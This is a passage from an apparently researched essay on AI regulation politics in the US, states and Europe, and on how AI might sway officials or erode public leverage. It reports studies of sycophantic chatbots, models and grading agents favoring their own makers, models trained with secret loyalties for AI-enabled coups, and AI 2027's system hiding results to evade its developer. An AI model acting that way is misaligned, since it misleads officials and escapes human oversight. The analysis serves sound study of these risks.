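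In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on these developers about disclosing risks, hiring auditors or reporting incidents. By mid-September, no part of the original package had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

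On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan published an outline that made the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so stricter state laws would survive. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

This is the closest a major federal bill has come to what most voters told Demand Progress they wanted. The election probably made it possible. Before November, Trahan needed Republican votes to pass anything, but in January her party will control the House, and that may have mattered more than what the election showed about voters' views on preemption. Unions, state legislators and other Democrats had also been pressing her since June.

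The new version isn't close to becoming law. Democrats will have 56 senators, most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto the bill. Keith reports that at a panel on December 1, Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year and Schruers expected only some movement. A federal floor would also leave companies a lot to contest, because someone has to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. That is easy to judge for reporting deadlines, but harder if one law requires more audits and the other requires better ones.

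Delay in Congress has mostly hurt the AI companies. A lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank, says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that as states pass more laws, it becomes harder for Congress to remove them. A ban on state AI laws would now take away protections that some voters already have, whereas in 2025 it would mostly have prevented laws that did not exist yet.

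### What California settled for

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on advanced AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

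About three-quarters of respondents favored the bill in polls its supporters commissioned, but more opposed it than favored it in a poll the California Chamber of Commerce commissioned. Each side described the bill in words that helped its case, and most respondents had probably never heard of it, so it isn't certain that the veto went against a real majority.

Newsom argued that because the bill regulated models by their size and cost, it would miss small models in dangerous uses and give the public a false sense of security. AI companies are also very important to California's economy, and Newsom had national ambitions. But some academic researchers and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill too. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. One veto followed by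 a weaker law falls well short of the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

SB 53 leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement. New York's RAISE Act also lost its strictest part, a ban on developers releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois has since joined California and New York by enacting SB 315, and Trahan's office listed all three as having safety laws for the most advanced models.

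In all of these states, the public got a binding law without the parts that would have cost developers most, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. But legislators may have left those parts out for an innocent reason, since it is easy to write a rule requiring a company to publish its plan, while nobody has a reliable test for whether a model's risks are unreasonable.

Public attention does not always produce the stricter law either. In October 2025, after parents had publicly blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. He vetoed the stricter AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that they would not foreseeably cause certain harms. Technology companies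 had lobbied hard against AB 1064. Newsom said its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on children's use of these products. The lobbying and his stated objection are both plausible explanations for the veto.

### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the broadest state law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' effects. The state postponed the law, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department then sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

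The timing suggests that the lawsuits played a part. They may have determined when Colorado weakened its act, and perhaps by how much. But Polis already wanted the act changed when he signed it in 2024, 19 months before Trump's executive order. He urged legislators to revise it and warned about its effect on the state's technology industry. Small companies and public bodies also complained that they would struggle to do the assessments.

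Federal pressure is easier to identify in Utah, where Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Chatbot companies would have needed a plan to protect children. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

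A letter from Trump's White House carries a lot of weight with Republican legislators, most of whom need his supporters in their primaries. HB 286 might have failed without it, since state legislatures drop many bills without any White House involvement. Four months later, Fiefia ran against a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. He may have won on issues other than his AI bill, but the result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win easily, at least in one district.

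In May 2026 the industry group CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, which sets rules for AI in employment, consumer services and products for young people. CCIA warned of fragmented regulation, but Lamont signed the bill. He had resisted broader versions in the two previous years, so the sponsors may have won him over by narrowing the bill.

### Promises at the White House

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. Their companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee AI risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it and it sets no penalty for companies that break it.

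Most Americans want more than this. In Demand Progress's poll, 86% said developers should have to meet national safety standards before they release a model, and 7% would let developers decide for themselves. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found that 80% wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, and 78% wanted AI systems to pass a government test before they make important decisions about people, such as whether to approve an insurance claim. The accord contains neither an agency nor a government test. The researchers chose proposals that had been popular with both parties in earlier surveys, and they used commercial online panels, so the survey's percentages may be too high.

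The companies made these promises far faster than Congress passes laws. Customers, investors and journalists can compare a company's conduct with its promise, and a later law could make the same duties compulsory. But the accord could placate voters, as Olney expected a weak railroad commission to do.

So far the accord doesn't seem to have had that effect. In October, after the signing, most people in ABC's poll still thought the government was doing too little, and most voters in CNBC's poll favored a pause. Many respondents may never have heard of the accord, so these polls can't show whether it would satisfy people who know about it.

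### Europe's delay and Britain's missing bill

The European Union passed a binding AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. A few days before the deadline, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review.

Companies had asked for more time, and European leaders feared falling further behind the United States and China. The bodies that write the act's technical standards were also running late, so companies would have had to follow rules without knowing exactly what counted as compliance. A short delay for that reason may well serve the public. If the EU postpones the duties again once the standards are ready, late standards will no longer explain the delay.

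The same amending law added bans, starting in December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers acted quickly on an easily understood harm while postponing duties that few people outside the industry could describe. Public attention may explain the difference, but a ban on a type of image is also simpler to write than a standard for fair hiring software.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the British public was among the most favorable to putting safety first. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill to introduce them. That month, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

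Ministers have wanted AI investment to revive economic growth, and they have tried to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration. They may also have doubted that any rules they wrote would still make sense a few years later. It would be very hard to show that companies caused the delay. Nobody in Parliament voted against the promised bill, so voters who wanted it can't use a voting record to identify its opponents and vote them out.

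### Is it easier to block a law than to pass one?

Most of the AI industry wanted Congress to ban state AI laws, and Congress has twice refused. It has also never passed binding safety rules for the companies that develop the most advanced models. This suggests that public opinion is better at blocking the industry's gains than at producing rules. But only about one in three of the policy changes that Gilens and Page studied took place. If each proposed ban had the same chance of passing, both would have failed 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3) even if the public had no influence. The two defeats are somewhat more surprising than this figure implies, because the president supported the second attempt and House leaders supported both.

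Congress did pass one binding law on a harm from AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2. But Meta, Google and other large technology companies supported the law, so its passage doesn't show that the public can get a law passed when the industry opposes it.

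State bills provide better tests. SB 53 and SB 5 became law over trade groups' objections, with little attention from ordinary voters. SB 1047 and AB 1064 were better known, and governors vetoed them. On these four bills, greater visibility did not help the public's side. One likely reason is that the better-known bills would have required more of companies, so the companies fought harder and the press had more to write about.

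Neither SB 53 nor SB 5 came from a mass campaign. A few committed legislators wrote them and brought them back in a milder form after earlier defeats, much like the champions in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. Public opinion may still have helped by making it politically safe to vote for them. A legislator who knows that three-quarters of voters want more regulation has little to fear from her constituents if she supports an AI bill, even if none of them has asked her to.

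## Can AI systems themselves win over officials?

AI systems can now do some of what lobbyists, donors and voters do to try to change an official's mind. A system could argue with an official, advise one who already relies on it, or send her thousands of messages that look like public opinion. It could do this without having aims of its own, because a company or campaign can direct it, or its training may have left it with an unintended bias.

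### Arguing with an official

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of AI against skilled human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved agreement compared with the control group.

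| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

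The best performers in every group except the random workers could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI systems still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They produced an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

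In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

None of these experiments tested officials making government decisions. The participants were paid survey-takers who risked nothing by changing their minds. A senator has staff who check claims, opposing lobbyists, earlier promises to keep and voters who may punish her. She probably also knows more about the issue, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points, versus 7.0 among the less informed). A lobbyist who meets her in person can't deliver 300 words in a second, even if an AI system prepared the arguments.

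When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to capture an official, though it could still matter just before a close vote. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

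Opponents of AI could use the same systems, which might help a small group of residents more than a company that can already afford good lobbyists. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. If the best models produced weaker arguments for a moratorium than against one, opponents would be at a disadvantage even with equal access.

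### Advising an official

Many officials already start conversations with AI systems regularly. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey in which the consulting firm Penta Group polled 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 27% said that it informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Daily users included 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats.

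*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, gives examples of how members of Congress and their staff use AI. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to the defense bill, including the words "Claude responded". Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about public health insurance on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. House guidance prohibits using AI to finalize legislation, but most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name anyone who had been disciplined for breaking them.

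State legislators may depend on AI even more because many have little staff support. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, speeches, emails to constituents and writing bills. States have passed most American AI laws, so their legislators' reliance on AI could matter more than Tuberville's.

Leaders elsewhere also consult chatbots. *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (Tavares, 2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has said he asks ChatGPT for a "second opinion". AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reports in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When the group asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that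 he had never used a chatbot in his capacity as minister.

### Flattery and favoritism

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. AlgorithmWatch had a model answer two invented emails from German politicians asking what the evidence on AI regulation supports. The model told a center-left politician that the evidence favored strong regulation and a center-right one that it favored caution, with "medium confidence" both times. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but each email also stated its sender's worries about the subject, so the model may have been responding to those rather than to the names. Similar changes made no difference in some of the group's other tests.

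Flattery alone wouldn't help AI companies, because a chatbot that agreed with everyone would make each official surer of what she already believed, including a senator who wanted to ban data centers. The larger danger is that flattery builds trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users preferred AI that validated them. An official who trusts a chatbot because it validates her may also be less careful with its advice about the company that made it.

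Some models favor their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how favorable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company more favorably than the others. The paper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Google or Meta. In one of the most extreme answers, DeepSeek's model was asked whether a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting OpenAI's data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It said no and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic."

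The average bias was much milder. Finke and Casper's scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is always entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the rest. xAI scored 0.15. But a model that scored near 1 would be useless, so even 0.15 may be a lot for a product that people trust.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar bias in practical advice. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged its effect on the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's was slightly biased against Google. Many of the biases were small, and the researchers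 had developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results can't be used to rank the companies fairly.

In another test, more relevant to regulators, Betley and colleagues gave AI coding agents a file of answers all written by one model but labeled as coming from different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. An agency that used AI to help compare developers' systems could run into the same bias.

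Hiding a model's identity from it might help. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI systems. On its public website, GPT-4o matched nearly all the good words with GPT. It showed no preference when the researchers used it through a software interface without telling it which model it was. When they told it that it was Gemini, it preferred Gemini. These models are old, and newer ones may be able to identify their maker without being told.

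None of these tests can detect a bias toward the AI industry as a whole. Finke and Casper measured whether a model treats its own company better than others, so a model equally soft on every AI company would score zero. The investment question has the same limitation. A legislator deciding whether to regulate the whole industry has more reason to worry about an industry-wide bias than about a bias toward one firm.

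They also don't show that a biased answer ever changed an official's decision. AlgorithmWatch mentions that chatbot advice may have become policy in April 2025, when new American tariffs matched a formula that several chatbots offered for fixing trade deficits. But it admits that nobody can prove where the formula came from, and the case had nothing to do with favoring AI companies.

Biased advice that changed policy would count as capture only if the companies had intended the bias. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies trained the favoritism into their models deliberately or accidentally, or failed to notice it emerging. Whatever its origin, a bias in a popular model would reach hundreds of offices at once. If ten advisers reach the same conclusion after asking the same chatbot, a minister may think they reached it independently.

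### Flooding an official with messages

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could recognize letters written by AI. Students wrote letters for and against policies on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote similar ones. Kreps and Kriner emailed about 32,000 letters to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Legislators' offices would presumably have answered fewer of the AI letters if they had recognized them, but the response rates differed by only 2% overall and not at all on three of the issues, as Kreps and Kriner reported for Brookings.

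The experiment measured replies rather than votes, so it showed only that the letters could pass as real. Since then, the models have improved greatly and anyone can use them. Companies also sell AI tools for writing to officials. In 2025, the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles considered rules to reduce sales of gas heaters in favor of electric heat pumps. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, the agency received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The agency's board rejected the rules 7 to 5 that June.

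When the agency contacted some of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it, according to CleanTechnica (2026). This is evidence of fraud in those cases, but it doesn't establish how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. Canary Media reported that the agency's attempts to verify the letters had been inconclusive. Some senders may have agreed to let software write for them, as people have long signed form letters. The effect on the vote is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times concluded that the comments "almost certainly" influenced the board, according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, but members may have had other reasons to oppose the rules.

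Officials received fake public comments before chatbots existed. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 internet rules were fake, and that broadband companies had funded a campaign responsible for millions of them. Many of those comments repeated the same few texts. An AI system can word each comment differently, which makes a campaign harder to spot.

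Congressional offices now use AI to sort letters from constituents. The British government says that a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about water policy into themes in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Unless someone checks who sent the letters, a summary that reports how many people raised each point could make a flood of AI-generated letters look like a widely held view.

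Mass-comment campaigns seem to have little effect on final federal rules, so the greater harm may be that officials start to ignore real letters. Suppose 900 residents write to a county board against a data center and 100 write in favor. If a company adds 5,000 generated letters in favor, 85% of the mail now supports the project. If the board realizes what has happened and ignores all its mail, the 900 opponents lose an easy way of being heard and would have to come to the meeting, where a crowd is much harder to fake.

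### Does hostility to AI protect the listener?

People who dislike AI might discount a message if they know AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

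The messages raised support by almost 10 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label and 0.1 points more than those who saw no label. Both differences could easily be due to chance, even though more than nine in ten of those who saw the AI label believed it. But older people reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

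Gallegos and colleagues did not ask participants how they felt about AI in general, so a strong dislike of it may still protect some people from being persuaded by it. But about half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2024. If ordinary worry offered much protection, the label should have had a larger effect, unless the study's online participants were unusually fond of AI. The study also used policies that few people had firm views on and a label that called the AI an expert. A label that read "written by an AI system for a company that wants this permit" might protect people better, mostly because it would reveal who was paying.

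Labels help even less when an official consults a chatbot herself, because she already knows it is AI and expects a useful answer. If her aide asks the chatbot and puts the answer in a memo, she may not know that AI produced it. Public hostility to AI protects her only if she shares it and acts on it while using the chatbot. An official can easily oppose AI companies and still rely on their products. Senator Warren, one of the industry's toughest critics, uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information, though that use is harmless.

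Voters can't correct for an official's trust in a chatbot, because they don't see her conversations with it. They can punish her for approving an unpopular data center, whatever persuaded her to do it. But they won't notice if a chatbot's summary left out the best argument for an audit, or if its list of witnesses omitted a critic. The official may not notice either, in which case she will sincerely describe the result as her own judgment. Voters who are hostile to AI could make the problem harder to see by giving officials a reason to hide how much they use it.

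The public could demand records instead. In Britain, the magazine New Scientist used a freedom of information request to get some of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts while he was technology secretary. They included a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch. The American Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so voters can't use it to find out what a senator asked a chatbot about an AI bill.

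## Would the public keep its leverage if AI did most of the work?

Voters can't see what a senator asks a chatbot, but they can still vote her out. Several researchers argue that more advanced AI could weaken this power and nearly every other kind of leverage the public has over its rulers. They rely on theory and historical analogies because they are writing about a future in which AI systems do most of the paid work and much of the work of governing.

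### What governments need from people

*Resources and Responsiveness*, by the political theorist David Wiens, treats leverage as the chance to withhold something a government needs, such as taxes, votes or military support. The table applies this idea to six things that people provide.

| What people provide | How they can withhold it | How AI might weaken the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes | Earn less or evade them | The government taxes AI companies instead |
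| Labor | Strike | AI systems and robots do the work |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders or join a revolt | Automated weapons and surveillance need few people |
| Officials | Refuse, delay, resign or leak | AI systems carry out the orders |
| Votes | Choose someone else | Elections continue but settle less |
| Public order | Protest or revolt | The government predicts unrest and stops it early |

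Soldiers' refusal to obey orders can be decisive. In June 1905, sailors on the Russian battleship *Potemkin* protested against rotten meat, and the captain ordered a firing squad to shoot the ringleaders. The squad joined the mutiny instead, according to *Nondemocratic Politics*, a chapter of Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but within hours the legislators voted to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

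### A loss of influence that nobody plans

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But governments and economies also can't run without people, and this may matter even more. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. AI could remove that reason in several steps:

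1. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors who do so can sell more cheaply.
2. Wages become a smaller part of the economy. In the United States, labor has received about 60% of national output for over a century.
3. The government comes to depend on taxes from AI profits, so it loses less if its citizens are poorly educated or unable to work.
4. It automates its offices, police and army because this saves money, because rival countries are doing it, and because AI systems don't challenge their superiors out of personal conviction.
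5. People still vote, but politicians rely on AI to write and interpret the laws, and taking away people's rights has become less costly.

The public could lose its leverage without anyone intending it. An official might automate a tax office only to shorten the lines, and a general who insists on human pilots may lose a war to an enemy that uses AI pilots.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to send everyone a monthly payment, would shift the problem from the economy to the state. A family whose taxes once helped fund the government would now depend on it for income, and an official who disliked the family's politics could threaten to stop the payments. They make a similar point about using the state to protect culture from AI, since a government that decides what AI may publish also gains power over what voters hear.

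People might become richer even as they lost leverage. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live well but have little say, from a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and think the worse one could end in human extinction. The steps toward the milder outcome are easier to believe because each resembles something governments and companies already do. The worse outcome also requires governments to stop protecting people's basic needs, but a government that lost its economic reason to protect them might still have other reasons.

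### The comparison with oil states

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a country that gets its income from AI with one that gets its income from oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of some countries with great natural wealth to end up with worse government or slower development. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a financial reason to educate them. Suppose a year of school costs $10,000 per pupil and raises the taxes each pupil will later pay by $15,000. The government gains $5,000 per pupil. If AI does the work the pupil would have done, the extra taxes disappear and the government loses $10,000, so it would need another reason to educate people.

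*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use by the token (the small pieces of text that AI models process), accepts this argument but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose rulers have spent much of their oil income on free schools, health care and public jobs for citizens. Saudis still can't vote for their national government. These monarchies suggest that a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may treat them generously while giving them little say.

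Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Most published studies find that it does, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only in certain periods or places, or a benefit to democracy. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship.

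Oil wealth is also a limited guide to what AI might do. It can replace tax revenue, but a government still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries. If AI replaced those people too, rulers would have more freedom than any oil monarch has had, so the historical record can't show how they would behave.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe a faster danger, in which a few people use AI to take power on purpose. Even dictators now need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, as they point out in a forum summary of *AI-enabled coups*. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that an established democracy would not be immune. Forethought, the research organization that published the report, lists three things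 that would make a coup easier:

- **AI workers loyal to one person.** A president could replace officials who might refuse an illegal order with AI systems trained to obey him.
- **Secret loyalties.** An executive could have engineers train a model to serve him when it matters. If the army later bought the model, its commanders might not find out until too late.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best system for planning, hacking or designing weapons to themselves and use it against everyone else.

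*How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own automated forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. The third is the hardest for voters to recognize because each measure can look like an ordinary reform.

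An AI system could also be better than a soldier at refusing illegal orders, if its developers trained it to do so and nobody could reverse the training. But a government may choose a supplier that imposes fewer restrictions. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and that OpenAI became the leading supplier of military AI. People protested, and OpenAI reportedly returned to the Pentagon to negotiate more safeguards after its first attempt failed to reassure the public.

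Public hostility therefore seems to have had some effect on a company with customers and a reputation to protect, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from replacing a supplier that had refused. A commander has to find many replacements when individual soldiers refuse, whereas replacing an AI supplier might take only one new contract.

### An unpopular company with the president's support

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a company, OpenBrain, that keeps the government's support although most people dislike it. OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. Rival companies ask for rules to slow it down, but the president is already on its side.

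The White House knows that AI is unpopular but believes that stopping would mean losing to China. It offers the public job training and unemployment insurance, points to a booming stock market, and focuses on the race. OpenBrain sees the executive branch as almost the only body that could stop it. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

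Secrecy and speed do much to protect OpenBrain in AI 2027. Only the company's staff and a few dozen officials know what its best systems can do, so people are angry about products that are already out of date. The systems go from matching the best human programmers in March 2027 to surpassing people at every intellectual task that December, with no federal election in between. AI 2027 says the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. Five years would include at least two federal elections, in which OpenBrain's political allies would have to defend their choices.

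Secrecy also fails later in the story, when a leaked memo reveals that the newest system is probably working against its makers. The public outcry leads the government to set up an oversight committee, but its members are company leaders and officials, and voters take no part in its decision whether to slow down. That decision determines which of two endings follows.

AI 2027 describes an AI system that tries to evade and control its developer, OpenBrain, much as a company might capture its regulator, by doing useful work while hiding results that would count against it. Public hostility to OpenBrain would not restrain such a system unless it led someone to inspect the system or shut it down.

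The scenario's political forecast is only an informed guess, and it may influence officials in unintended ways. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that he had read the scenario, and objects that readers broadly take it as a warning about competition with China instead of unsafe AI. An official who reads it that way would have one more reason to protect an unpopular company.

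### When is a revolt worth fearing?

If elections failed, people could still threaten to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson give a simple condition for such a threat to be credible in *Nondemocratic Politics*. Let θ (theta) be the share of income that goes to the rich, and μ (mu) the share of all income that a revolt would destroy. Everyone else now lives on the remaining 1 − θ. After a successful revolt they would divide everything left, which is 1 − μ. They gain if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, or more simply if

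θ > μ

The two cases in the table are illustrations with invented numbers, for a country whose total income is 100.

| | Illustration A | Illustration B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of income that goes to the rich (θ) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share that revolt would destroy (μ) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Everyone else's income without a revolt | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone else's income after a revolt | 60 | 10 |
| Is the threat credible? | Yes | No |

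If we ignore the cost of collecting taxes, the rich in illustration A can prevent a revolt by giving up 10, because the others would then have 60 whether or not they revolted. In illustration B, people have a much better reason to be angry, but the rich can safely give them nothing. Greater inequality alone would make revolt more attractive, and it doesn't in illustration B only because the damage from a revolt has grown even more.

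AI could raise both θ and μ. If a few owners received most of the income from AI, θ would rise. A revolt might also destroy more if the owners could switch off the systems that ran farms, banks and power stations, and this would raise μ. Acemoglu and Robinson also use μ loosely for the difficulty of organizing, so better surveillance would increase it too.

But AI could lower μ. Revolutions are often destructive partly because skilled managers and engineers flee or stop working. An automated factory needs few of them, so rebels who captured one intact and could give its systems orders might keep nearly all its output. So whether AI makes revolt more or less credible depends a good deal on who can control the systems after the government falls.

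The basic model also assumes that every revolt succeeds. If a failed revolt leaves people with nothing, and p is the chance of success, the condition becomes p × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ. People in illustration A would revolt only if their chance of success was above 83% (50 ÷ 60). If the rich took 80 and revolt still destroyed only 40% of income, people would revolt at any chance above 33% (20 ÷ 60), since they would have less to lose. An automated army could reduce their chance of success below 33%.

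None of these calculations makes a mass revolt desirable or easy to organize. Olson described how hard it is to organize large groups. That difficulty applies to revolts too, and movements that overcome it rarely last long, because people tire and go back to their lives.

### Could democracy survive without workers?

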